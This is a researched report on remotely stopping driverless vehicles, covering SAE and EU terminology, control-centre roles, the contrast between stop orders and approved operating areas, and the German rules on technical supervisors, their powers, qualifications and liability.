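# Stopping automated vehicles remotely: who may order it, how it is done, and how it differs from standing limits on operation

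## What remote supervision of a driverless vehicle consists of

Remote supervision consists of people outside an automated vehicle watching over it, helping it when it cannot proceed and, in exceptional cases, stopping it. In this report, an automated vehicle is one whose driving system does all the driving, with no driver on board. Robotaxis are the best-known example, but shuttles and delivery vehicles raise the same issues. Stop authority here means the power of a person or body to halt such a vehicle when it would otherwise be free to run.

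Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where firefighters have laid a hose across the road. Its driving system (the sensors, computers and software that steer and brake) detects a long, low object that it cannot classify. The taxi stops short of the hose and sends a request to a control centre, where a remote supervisor looks at the camera images, recognises the hose and either proposes another route or keeps the taxi where it is. Meanwhile, a fleet manager, who oversees all of the company's vehicles, routes other taxis away from the street. If the taxi is blocking a fire engine and cannot move on its own, a field worker goes to it and drives it away manually. If the driving system had misclassified the hose as a shadow, it would not have sent a request, and only someone already watching could have stopped the taxi.

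A real case resembles the hose example. According to Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, a vehicle from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, apparently drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke on 20 June 2026, and the company recalled all of its automated vehicles.

### The driving task and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. This standard, published by an association of engineers, also defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The current edition dates from 30 April 2021, and a standards catalogue still listed it as the latest in March 2026. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a nearly identical version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving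 automation systems* (2021), which differs only in its number, name and minor editorial points. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor under the same title that has been in preparation since August 2023, so the wording below may change.

The dynamic driving task (here simply the driving task) covers everything that operating a vehicle in traffic requires in real time. SAE International lists steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals. The definition leaves out strategic functions, such as deciding whether and when to travel or choosing the destination. Deciding that a trip must end is also strategic, so a person can do it without driving and leave the driving system to brake and steer the vehicle to a stop.

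The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the driving system to work, e.g. certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A Level 4 system, the kind at issue here, does the whole driving task inside its domain. It must also respond on its own when it leaves the domain or when a relevant part fails. SAE International calls this response the fallback. In its example, a vehicle in a geofenced city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. During the fallback, the system may temporarily run outside its domain, and the designers may limit the vehicle's speed.

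### What counts as a safe stop

The fallback of a Level 4 vehicle ends in a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the design domain among the reasons for entering it. The vehicle reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Following EU rules, *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a manoeuvre intended to minimise traffic risks by stopping the vehicle safely.

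Neither definition requires the vehicle to leave the carriageway. The first part of the ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres sets requirements for the two simplest types, a stop in a straight line and a stop in the lane, according to the scope reproduced in ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*. A vehicle can therefore complete its manoeuvre correctly and still block an ambulance.

The term "minimal risk condition" has a further ambiguity. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an attainable condition from an expected one. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition takes account of the vehicle and the surroundings but not of weaknesses in the driving system. A vehicle that stops in a live lane next to an empty shoulder because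 its software cannot manage the lane change has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense, but people often use it in the expected sense, and according to the Stanford analysis, J3016 itself does so in places. A remote supervisor who reads "minimal risk condition" on a screen can therefore infer that the vehicle has stopped, but not that it is in a good place.

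The driving system may also fail so badly that it can no longer control the vehicle's motion. For this case, SAE International describes a failure mitigation strategy, in which a vehicle function separate from the driving system brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. This stop is cruder than a minimal risk manoeuvre because no working driving system remains to find a better place to stop.

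### Who does the work

Wolf and colleagues divide the people behind an automated fleet into a fleet manager, a remote operator and a field operator. They compared 21 publications, discussed the result with experts from vehicle automation, fleet operation, mobile communications and testing, and studied the work of on-board safety drivers at two locations. They note that companies such as Waymo and Zoox have published no scientific account of their methods, so what follows is a reasoned model of a control centre, not a description of how the largest fleets run theirs.

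The fleet manager monitors many or all of the vehicles, spots abnormalities, plans routes and schedules, and answers emergency calls. The remote operator, one of the people this report calls remote supervisors, deals with one vehicle at a time, using its video, its data and a map. The field operator, or field worker, unplugs and checks the vehicle before service and goes out to it when remote help fails. German law has a separate role in this area, called technical supervision.

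The fleet manager and the remote operator have separate roles because of the attention each requires. Wolf and colleagues rely on an argument by Dix and colleagues that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at once, because understanding one traffic scene demands too much. In a small fleet, one person may still hold both posts in turn, and a fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator from that moment.

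SAE International divides the work slightly differently. Its term "fleet operations" covers readiness checks, dispatching, managing emergencies, providing or summoning remote assistance, and acting as the responsible contact for police and emergency services. An operating company can distribute these functions among its staff as it likes, so job titles are an unreliable guide for anyone setting up a control centre. Two companies may both employ a "remote assistant" but give that person quite different powers over the vehicle.

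### Four kinds of remote work

Remote monitoring means observing the vehicle's status, the traffic around it and its interior. The supervisor may conclude that something more is necessary. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) places monitoring at level 0 of a six-step scale because it gives the person no way to send input to the driving system. In the model of Wolf and colleagues, nobody watches an individual vehicle most of the time. The driving system sends data on its condition and position, the fleet manager oversees the fleet, and a remote operator connects only if the vehicle or the fleet manager requests it.

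Remote assistance means helping the vehicle while it keeps driving itself. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes J3016, in which a remotely located human provides information or advice "in order to facilitate trip continuation" when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. The supervisor might approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed, suggest a different one, or identify the object ahead as a hose. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, likewise describes assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control. However, when a supervisor sends the vehicle outside its design domain, into an area its own software would have avoided, the driving system can no longer prevent collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues hold that the supervisor must then monitor it throughout.

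Remote driving means that a person performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. According to FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), the remote driver may overrule the driving system to control steering and speed. Remote driving is not driving automation, even if the vehicle has a Level 4 system.

J3016 defines only two of these kinds of remote work, assistance and driving. An order to stop fits poorly under either, because it does not help the trip continue and the person who gives it need not operate the brakes. The vocabulary from BSI (2023), the British standards body, explicitly excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

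Wolf and colleagues treat remote intervention as a category separate from remote assistance and remote driving. In remote intervention, the supervisor directly influences the vehicle's movement, status or visibility to others, overriding the vehicle without cooperating with it or driving it. This includes bringing the vehicle to a safe halt, releasing it to start or resume a trip, deactivating the driving system, switching the vehicle off, and using its horn or lights. It excludes using the turn indicators, because the driving task depends on them. According to their comparison, many earlier publications either omit intervention or include it under assistance or driving.

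Wolf and colleagues think that the fleet manager could also intervene, because an intervention is brief, but they doubt that someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about one street to do so. Their suggestion is also not quite consistent with their statement elsewhere that the fleet manager makes no safety-critical decisions, since ordering a vehicle to stop in moving traffic is surely a safety-critical decision.

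The table below lists the resulting powers over the vehicle's motion. It follows Wolf and colleagues' division of tasks and draws on Shi and colleagues for remote assistance and remote driving.

| Role | Can do to the vehicle's motion | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Steer, brake and accelerate; begin a minimal risk manoeuvre unprompted | Resume the trip after that manoeuvre without a remote person's release |
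| Remote supervisor, monitoring | Nothing directly | Change the motion without switching to another kind of work |
| Remote supervisor, assisting | Identify objects; propose or approve a manoeuvre | Steer or brake; force through a proposal that the driving system rejects |
| Remote supervisor, driving | Steer, brake and accelerate in real time | Control the vehicle once the connection fails |
| Remote supervisor, intervening | Trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre; release the vehicle; deactivate its driving system | Steer the vehicle to its stopping place |
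| Fleet manager | Change routes; order a stop, if the operator permits it | Drive or assist without taking on the remote operator's role |
| Field worker | Drive the vehicle by hand on site, or remove it | Affect the motion before arriving |

### Where the terms still conflict

Some of the disagreement is only about names. J3016 avoids "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently. Bogdoll and colleagues say that, strictly, it means remote driving, while other researchers use it for every kind of remote help. A document before a United Nations road-safety working party uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance, but Bogdoll and colleagues reserve it for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. Companies also use trade names, including Waymo's fleet response, Zoox's TeleGuidance and Aurora's Teleassist.

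"Intervention" is more confusing because it has two meanings that bear on stopping. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes the EU's type-approval rules for driving systems, which provide for a "remote intervention operator". This operator takes over the tasks of an on-board operator from outside the vehicle but may not drive, which remains the driving system's task. The definition does not mention overriding the vehicle, which is the core of intervention for Wolf and colleagues. A contract for "remote intervention" may therefore cover a binding power to halt the vehicle or merely a person to consult.

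Bogdoll and colleagues raise a different objection, to J3016 itself. Classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the driving system must perform alone under the standard's definition of assistance. Strictly, then, telling the vehicle "that is a hose" fits none of the standard's categories for what a remote supervisor does, although many companies offer this service.

Shi and colleagues, writing in June 2026, try to settle such cases with a single test. They divide the driving system's work into sensing, planning and acting, and ask where the vehicle processes the remote person's input. The work is remote assistance if the vehicle uses the input for sensing or planning, and remote driving if the input goes directly to the controllers or actuators, whatever equipment the person uses. A supervisor might turn a steering wheel to show how to pass a shadow that the vehicle has mistaken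 for an obstacle, and this would still be assistance if the vehicle only interpreted the input and drove itself. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of remote assistance and remote driving, not as a separate form, because a person can only monitor for some purpose.

The test settles the case of the hose, but it handles the order to stop badly. Shi and colleagues report the category of remote intervention but do not adopt it (Maria-Magdalena Wolf is an author of both papers). Instead, they give "proactive deactivation by remote assistant in case of a vehicle defect" as an example of assistance. Deactivation ends the trip, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition of assistance as serving to facilitate the trip's continuation.

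Applied strictly, the test would also classify stop commands by which part of the vehicle they act on. A button that makes the planning software look for a place to stop at the kerb would count as assistance, and one that acts on the brakes would count as remote driving, though the person pressing it has made the same decision. The classification matters because Shi and colleagues allow the driving system to verify, replan or override an assistant's input. That is a sensible safeguard for a proposed detour around a hose, but for an order to stop it would let the system overrule the person whose task is to halt the vehicle. The specification for a control centre should therefore state, for each stop command, whether the driving system may refuse or delay it, however the command is classified.

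## How an order to stop differs from a standing limit on operation

A standing limit sets in advance where and under what conditions a vehicle may run, while an order to stop halts a vehicle that has permission to run. If the street with the fire hose had been outside the taxi's approved area, the taxi would not have gone there, and nobody would have had to make a decision during the fire. Because the street was inside the area, only the taxi's own software or a remote supervisor could keep it off the hose.

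An order to stop leaves a vehicle's permission to operate in place. Once firefighters have finished, a taxi they stopped can continue under its existing approvals, whereas a vehicle whose area approval has ended needs a new decision from an authority. Whether a vehicle needs such a decision to resume is a useful test for arrangements that resemble both an order to stop and a standing limit.

### How German law fixes the limits

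The clearest example of standing limits is a German ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, last amended on 12 May 2026. It sets the conditions for regular driverless operation on public roads. TÜV SÜD's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2025), a set of slides from a German testing company, outlines three steps: the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, a state road traffic authority approves the operating area, and a local office registers the vehicle. On federal motorways, the state-owned company Autobahn GmbH decides whether to approve the area instead.

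The slides also distinguish the operating area from the operational design domain. TÜV SÜD's example of a design domain is urban traffic in central Europe, with its climate, roads and surroundings, while its example of an operating area is one specific route. A vehicle may therefore be technically able to drive in places where it has no permission to operate.

Under section 7 of the ordinance, the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it) defines the operating area and the authority approves it. Section 8 requires the keeper to submit a digital map of the route network and a description of the purpose and conditions of operation. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), recommendations from committees of the chamber that represents the federal states, explain that the map must be specific because the authority would otherwise have to check every road in any large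 region a keeper named. The keeper must also prove that someone can deactivate the driving system anywhere in the area at any time, so German law makes the power to stop a vehicle a precondition of the standing limit.

Under section 9(2), the authority examines whether the vehicle can handle the area on its own, according to its operating permit, and whether the roads meet the vehicle's technical requirements. It also examines whether the vehicle would obstruct traffic or significantly endanger people beyond the existing risk from ordinary local traffic, and whether other public interests, such as protection from noise and emissions, weigh against approval. The authority must disregard unforeseeable circumstances, such as force majeure.

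The government's draft did not contain that exclusion. The Bundesrat committees proposed it because, in their view, an authority cannot judge in advance whether an area is suitable in every conceivable case, so the draft wording made it objectively impossible to approve any area. They considered the exclusion acceptably safe because a vehicle that meets unforeseeable circumstances switches to the minimal risk state, the German legal term for the minimal risk condition. The authority therefore does not assess sudden floods when it approves an area, and the approval does not bar vehicles from a flooded street.

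Section 9(5) lets the authority attach conditions at any time if they are needed to keep the approval requirements met. The ordinance gives the example of a temporary ban on carrying passengers and goods when operation begins. The approval also does not guarantee that the area stays available. The committees added this rule, now section 7(4), to leave room for competing uses of the same streets.

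Section 10 requires the authority to revoke the approval on learning, for example, that the keeper has used the driving system outside the area, that nobody can reliably deactivate it any more, or that the keeper has breached a condition in a way that may endanger traffic or people. The words "on learning" reflect another proposal by the committees, which argued that the authority cannot watch the vehicles continuously and depends on information from third parties.

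Temporary suspension under section 10(4) is narrower. The authority may use it only if the road infrastructure temporarily falls short of what the vehicle needs and the holder of the approval cannot show that operation is still safe. (The Federal Motor Transport Authority can also suspend the vehicle's own operating permit, which may take every vehicle of the type out of service.) Suspension responds to an event, as an order to stop does, but it withdraws the permission itself, so by the test above it is a change to a standing limit.

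### Five points of comparison

The table compares three kinds of standing limit with the order to stop on the five points, using details from German law.

| | Operational design domain | Approved operating area | Permit condition | Order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When someone decides | During development | Before operation starts | With the approval or at any later time | During operation, in response to an event |
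| Who decides | Manufacturer; the Federal Motor Transport Authority examines the vehicle | Keeper defines; state authority or Autobahn GmbH approves | The authority that grants the permit or approval | Usually a remote supervisor |
| Information used | Tests, simulations, hazard analysis | Route map, operating permit, expert reports, site visit | Application documents, later checks | Camera images, vehicle data, calls from the scene |
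| Duration | Until the manufacturer changes the design and the Authority approves the change | Until the authority revokes or suspends the approval | Until its end date, or until the authority changes it | Until an authorised person releases the vehicle |
| Result of a breach | The vehicle starts its fallback | The vehicle must enter the minimal risk state at the boundary; if it runs on, the approval is at risk and a fine is possible | The authority must revoke if the breach may endanger traffic or people | The vehicle keeps moving unless another safeguard stops it |

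The distinction in the timing row is not always clear-cut, because an authority can add a condition during operation. Such a condition still differs from an order to stop because it covers all future trips of a certain kind, such as every trip through an underpass in heavy rain, while an order to stop covers particular vehicles now.

An authority approving an operating area also has much more information than a remote supervisor ordering a stop. According to the fee schedule in the government's draft, printed by the Bundesrat, processing an application for an operating area includes a site visit, establishing the facts and coordinating with third parties, for a fee of 790.60 to 79,060 euros. A remote supervisor may have one camera image and a few seconds, but sees the street as it is now, while the authority saw it months or years earlier.

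The cost estimates in the same document show that the two instruments work on different timescales. State authorities expected one follow-up check a year in 10 per cent of the operating areas, while prospective operators expected at least 25 fault reports a week for a keeper with four vehicles. Both figures are guesses made before regular operation began, and many fault reports would not call for a stop. Even so, checks this infrequent cannot respond to individual events.

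Orders to stop and standing limits also fail in different ways. Standing limits bind people and companies, who can disobey them. An order from a control centre acts on the vehicle, so it usually fails because the signal does not arrive or the system does not respond. Section 17 of the ordinance makes it a regulatory offence to run a vehicle outside its approved area or during a suspension. It does not list breaching a condition or failing to stop a vehicle as offences, although other laws may cover both. If the ability to stop a vehicle is missing, the ordinance's main sanction is loss of the area approval.

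A standing limit can also stop a vehicle without anyone ordering a stop. Under Annex 1 of the ordinance, when a vehicle reaches the boundary of an approved area, the driving system must put it into the minimal risk state. A person may then drive it onward manually.

### Four hard cases

Suppose that a street inside the approved area floods for the first time after a storm. The authority had no reason to consider this possibility, so no standing limit keeps vehicles out. Annex 1 requires the driving system to adapt its path and speed to weather and road conditions, such as rain, smoke that obstructs the view, and potholes, and to stop if necessary. If the sensors recognise the water as an obstacle, the vehicle's fallback stops it. If they mistake it for wet asphalt, only a person's order can stop the vehicle in time. A person is also needed to keep the rest of the fleet away, since each vehicle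 would otherwise have to detect the flood separately. Suspending the area approval could arguably be justified if the damage to the road lasted for days, but it is too slow to stop the first vehicle.

A failure of traffic signals may be grounds for a standing limit, but the authority may not be able to suspend a vehicle's approval quickly enough to respond to it. The condition of the road infrastructure is one of the few grounds for temporary suspension. Under the government's draft, the manufacturer describes the infrastructure the vehicle needs, such as radio signals from traffic lights. If a vehicle depends on these signals, a condition of its approval is no longer met when they fail.

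The driving system should be able to handle a single junction where the traffic lights have failed. Annex 1 requires it to recognise defects in road equipment, especially after storms, though its examples are damaged signs and markings, not failed traffic lights. It must also recognise directions from police officers, and if it cannot work out who has priority, it must fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre. A citywide blackout is different, as the one in San Francisco illustrates, because many vehicles may meet the same difficulty at once and can block the junctions even if each responds correctly. No vehicle's fallback takes account of that, so a person who oversees the fleet has to decide whether to hold vehicles back.

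If the organisers of a demonstration have announced it, the keeper or the authority can set a temporary standing limit that excludes the affected streets for the afternoon. The keeper cannot object that the approval covers those streets, since section 7(4) gives no right to their availability. If a march forms spontaneously, a vehicle that detects people on the road will stop for them, which protects them from a collision but may leave the vehicle standing in the middle of the crowd. It is better to stop a few streets earlier, but nothing around the vehicle there indicates a problem, so someone who knows about the march has to order the stop or the detour. Police officers may do this on the spot or through an emergency geofence, a temporary boundary that looks like a standing limit but is an order for one event.

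The fourth case is a vehicle that leaves its design domain by itself, for example when fog comes down during a drive. The system is then meant to perform the fallback without human help, as J3016 requires. In its reasons for the draft, printed by the Bundesrat, the German government likewise says that the vehicles can put themselves into the minimal risk state when they reach their limits. It adds that this state is not always a standstill, because a vehicle on a motorway should generally avoid stopping on the carriageway. The European definition, by contrast, requires a stable, stopped state. For a supervisor, the German reading means that a vehicle reported to be in the minimal risk state may still be moving, and that stopping it may take a separate order.

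A vehicle can leave its operating area without leaving its design domain, or leave its design domain while still in its operating area. If it crosses from an approved street into an identical one next to it, it is still inside its design domain and could drive on safely, but it must stop because it has no permission to operate there. Fog can take a vehicle out of its design domain on a street that the authority has approved, and rules about the area do not cover that change.

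In each of these cases, the fallback works only if the driving system detects that something is wrong, and human supervision does not fully make up for this. The *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides by the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, which is behind the ordinance, explains that the person responsible for technical supervision can deactivate the vehicle from outside but is not a substitute driver and need not watch it constantly. The system must alert that person when a manoeuvre needs approval or the driving system needs deactivating. A vehicle that misclassifies floodwater as wet asphalt therefore sends no alert, like the taxi that misclassifies a hose as a shadow. Nobody then orders a stop unless a passenger, the police or another vehicle reports the flood.

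### Better rules or more discretion

Operators and legislators have good reasons to handle exceptional events like these in advance, through better standing limits. A company that knows its vehicles may not use a certain underpass after heavy rain can plan its service and program its software accordingly. Engineers can test a limit by running a simulated vehicle up to the boundary a thousand times and counting how often it stops. Standing limits are also easier to review, because the authority must consult the municipality concerned before it approves an area, and a company can contest a condition much more easily than a decision that a supervisor made within three seconds. A limit programmed into the vehicle also works when the radio link fails or the supervisor is busy with another vehicle.

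The main reply is the committees' reasoning for section 9(2), that nobody can list every exceptional event beforehand and an authority that had to do so could not approve anything. A limit meant to catch more events also forbids more harmless trips. A ban on all operation in heavy rain would keep some vehicles out of floodwater, but it would take hundreds of others off passable streets, including those carrying people home. The authority also learns of breaches mainly from others, so a limit that the vehicle does not enforce by itself may go unenforced for some time.

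A supervisor with discretion to order a stop can respond to events that a list of limits omits, such as a burst water main, a film set or an escaped horse. The committees, however, relied little on human judgement and expected the vehicle to enter the minimal risk state in unforeseeable circumstances. That expectation is reasonable when the driving system recognises that an event is beyond its abilities, but not when it misreads the event, which is when an order to stop matters most.

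Discretion depends on someone noticing a problem in time and judging it correctly. A needless stop can block a fire engine, and two supervisors may treat the same scene differently. Those who favour discretion may reply that judgement can be tested. Section 14(2) of the ordinance requires the assistants of technical supervision to complete training with a practical examination that includes simulated operating faults. An operator can also log each order and review whether it was sensible, but the review does not show whether the next supervisor will order a stop in time.

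On balance, standing limits should cover whatever is foreseeable and can be described in terms a vehicle or an authority can check, and discretionary stops should be kept for the rest. German law roughly follows this division, but the line between the two is not yet settled in practice. TÜV SÜD reported in September 2025 that it was still unclear how to carry out some requirements, including the approval of operating areas, and that authorities had yet to build up knowledge. A working group at the Federal Motor Transport Authority was simulating an approval procedure to find out how it would run.

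A hazard that at first calls for an order to stop can also justify a standing limit once it recurs. The first flood in an underpass may be unforeseeable, and a supervisor has to deal with it. After the third, the authority can hardly call the flooding force majeure, and it can use section 9(5) to attach a condition that closes the underpass to automated vehicles when heavy rain is forecast. To do this, the authority has to know about the earlier floods, but it does not monitor the area itself. An operator can provide the evidence by recording where and why its supervisors order stops and reporting recurring causes to the authority.

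## Who may order a stop, and how the law appoints them

German law gives the power to stop an automated vehicle remotely to a human being, the technical supervisor. Sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) define the role, which the statute calls technical supervision (Technische Aufsicht), and the AFGBV, the ordinance that also governs operating areas, sets the qualifications. Britain plans to license operators, which will usually be companies, while Japan requires a company with a permit to appoint a supervisor. These differences affect whom a court or an authority can hold to account when a stop comes too late.

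Parliament altered the government's 2021 bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, before adopting it, so the bill is not a reliable guide to the law in force. For example, a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, gave section 1d(4) its present wording. That section defines the minimal risk state, which the vehicle enters on its own or when the technical supervisor prompts it. Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2026), published by a state trade inspectorate, reproduces the version of the act in force since 16 January 2026.

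Two later bills also concern the Act. As introduced, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) did not change sections 1d and 1f, but it changed one numbered item in section 1e so that an EU type-approval could replace the German operating permit. The Bundestag adopted this bill with amendments on 26 March 2026, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), sent to the Bundesrat on 14 August 2026, would amend the Act again. Operators should therefore check the latest wording before relying on it.

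### What the vehicle must allow

Section 1d(3) defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. Section 1e(2) lists the equipment the vehicle needs for this. Under no. 8, the technical supervisor or the occupants must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. Deactivation ends the automated trip without cutting the power, and the vehicle must then put itself into the minimal risk state by stopping in the safest possible place and switching on its hazard lights.

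Under the government's reasons for the AFGBV, by contrast, a vehicle can be in the minimal risk state while still moving. The Act ranks above the AFGBV, so the two are compatible only if the minimal risk state includes the drive to the stopping place. A supervisor who has deactivated a vehicle can expect it to stop, but should wait for confirmation that it has.

To support the supervisor, the list also requires the vehicle to report any impairment of its functions without delay, and to leave the supervisor enough time to respond when it requests approval or deactivation. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the vehicle must enter the minimal risk state by itself. This rule protects the power to stop, since the vehicle may not keep driving when its supervisor cannot reach it.

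The Act does not require constant monitoring, so a supervisor may be able to stop a vehicle at any moment of a trip yet never look at it.

### A power to stop, and a narrower duty

The better reading of the Act is that the technical supervisor may stop the vehicle on their own initiative, for any reason connected with safety. No provision states this outright, but it follows from several read together. Section 1e(2) no. 8 requires that the supervisor be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time, and does not require the vehicle to send a signal first. Section 1d(4) presupposes that the supervisor can bring about the minimal risk state. Requiring a means of stopping that is always available would make little sense if the supervisor could use it only at the vehicle's request.

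The duty to stop is narrower. Under section 1f(2) no. 2, the technical supervisor must deactivate the driving system without delay when the vehicle indicates, by a visible, audible or other perceptible signal, that this is necessary. The wording does not cover a supervisor who notices a danger that the vehicle has missed.

A comparison with section 1b suggests this was deliberate. That section applies to drivers of Level 3 vehicles, who may turn their attention away from the road while the system drives. They must take over when the system asks them to, or when they recognise, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. Parliament enacted the second of these duties in 2017 and did not repeat it for technical supervisors in 2021. The difference is understandable, because a driver sits in the vehicle and can see the road, while a technical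 supervisor may be responsible for a vehicle without watching it.

There are two arguments for a broader duty. Section 1f(2) no. 3 requires the supervisor to evaluate signals about the system's functional status and to take any measures necessary for traffic safety. Those measures could include deactivation even if the vehicle has not requested it, although the duty still begins with a signal. The general law of negligence could go further. If a supervisor watching the camera image sees the taxi heading for the fire hose and does nothing, a court might well find a breach of the ordinary duty of care, though sections 1d to 1f do not settle the question.

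The duty in no. 2 also adds less protection than it may appear to, because section 1e(2) no. 7 already requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk state without help when it reaches a limit of its system or when a technical fault impairs its automated driving. The driving system can therefore usually stop by itself if it detects the problem, and it sends no signal if it misreads the scene. The signal to deactivate matters mainly between these cases, for example when the system detects that a sensor is deteriorating but does not yet have to stop.

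An operator can close much of this gap by instructing its supervisors to order a stop whenever a credible warning reaches the control room, whether from the vehicle, a passenger, the police or another vehicle in the fleet. Supervisors then owe this duty to their employer, and the instruction may influence what a court regards as reasonable care.

### The vehicle may refuse a manoeuvre but not a deactivation

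The Act treats an order to stop differently from an instruction to move. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the taxi could pass only by crossing a solid line. Continuing would break a traffic rule, so section 1e(2) no. 3 requires the taxi to enter the minimal risk state. Under no. 4, it then proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic safety.

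For other impairments, section 1e(3) allows the vehicle to prompt the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle then carries out itself. Under section 1e(2) no. 5, the vehicle must check the specified manoeuvre and, if it would endanger road users or bystanders, must enter the minimal risk state instead of carrying it out. The supervisor may have missed a cyclist beside the taxi, or the picture may be a second old. In such cases, the vehicle's sensors provide a better basis for the decision.

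Deactivation involves no comparable check. The driving system may choose where to stop, because it has to look for the safest possible place, but it may not judge whether to stop. For German law, this resolves a difficulty in the classification by Shi and colleagues, under which a vehicle could override a remote assistant's input even when that input is an order to stop.

An operator's software should distinguish between specifying a manoeuvre and deactivating the driving system. A button labelled "stop at the next kerb" might only specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle could refuse, for example because a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The vehicle would then enter the minimal risk state somewhere else. Both buttons stop the vehicle if everything works, but the vehicle cannot refuse a deactivation, so a supervisor who needs certainty should have that button within reach.

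After a stop of this kind, the vehicle can resume only if both its own system and the supervisor allow it. Either can bring the vehicle to a standstill, but the supervisor cannot make it carry out a dangerous manoeuvre, and it cannot cross the solid line without the supervisor's approval. This arrangement is sensible for preventing collisions but less suitable when standing still is itself the danger, for example when the taxi blocks an ambulance. If the vehicle's system then rejects the manoeuvre, only a person on site can move it.

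### Who may hold the role

Under section 13(6) of the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, a vehicle's keeper may act as technical supervisor if qualified, and otherwise must appoint a qualified natural person. A company that keeps a fleet always has to appoint someone, because a company cannot hold a degree or a driving licence. It must also provide the rooms and computer systems that the work requires.

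Section 14(1) sets four requirements for the supervisor:

- a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aeronautical engineering
- successful completion of the manufacturer's training for the vehicle concerned
- a valid driving licence for the vehicle's class
- reliability, which the authority judges from a certificate of good conduct and extracts from the driving registers, with more than three penalty points ruling a person out

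A technical supervisor must have an engineering qualification. A master mechanic may take responsibility for the vehicle's maintenance under section 13(2), but a master mechanic's certificate alone is not enough to be a technical supervisor. An engineering qualification helps someone interpret fault messages. It is less obviously useful for judging whether a taxi can pass a fire scene, which calls for the kind of knowledge that experienced drivers and dispatchers have.

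Section 14(2) of the ordinance reduces the problem by allowing the technical supervisor, with the keeper's consent, to use other suitable people to carry out the supervisor's duties. They need at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the technical supervisor must document that they have passed.

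Helpers need a driving licence only if they drive the vehicle manually or approve manoeuvres. The ordinance does not list deactivation among these tasks, so a helper who only stops vehicles apparently needs no licence. This makes sense, because ordering a stop requires less knowledge of traffic rules than sending a taxi across a solid line. The technical supervisor still holds the statutory duties and uses the helpers to fulfil them, so an operator should record which supervisor each helper is working for at any given time.

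The keeper must submit the supervisor's documents when applying for an operating area and must report any additional or replacement staff without delay. Under section 1g of the Act, both the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the authority responsible for the area may collect the supervisor's full name and proof of qualification, as far as they need these for monitoring. The rules are stricter while a company tests driverless technology, when section 16(3) of the ordinance requires a technical supervisor at the scene and permanent monitoring.

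The Act's sections on technical supervision and sections 13 and 14 of the ordinance do not specify where the supervisor must sit during regular operation or limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee. Their wording allows a control room in another city, or in principle another country, if the supervisor meets the requirements and the radio link is reliable.

### What the supervisor is liable for

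An accident victim will usually turn first to the vehicle's keeper and the keeper's insurer. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for damage caused by the operation of the vehicle, regardless of fault. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), says this rule keeps accident victims fully protected. It considers the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the biggest open problem.

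An injured person who sues the technical supervisor would ordinarily have to prove a negligent breach of duty under general tort law. Section 18 of the Act presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but this presumption does not fit the technical supervisor, who does not drive. Since the 2021 reform, the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.

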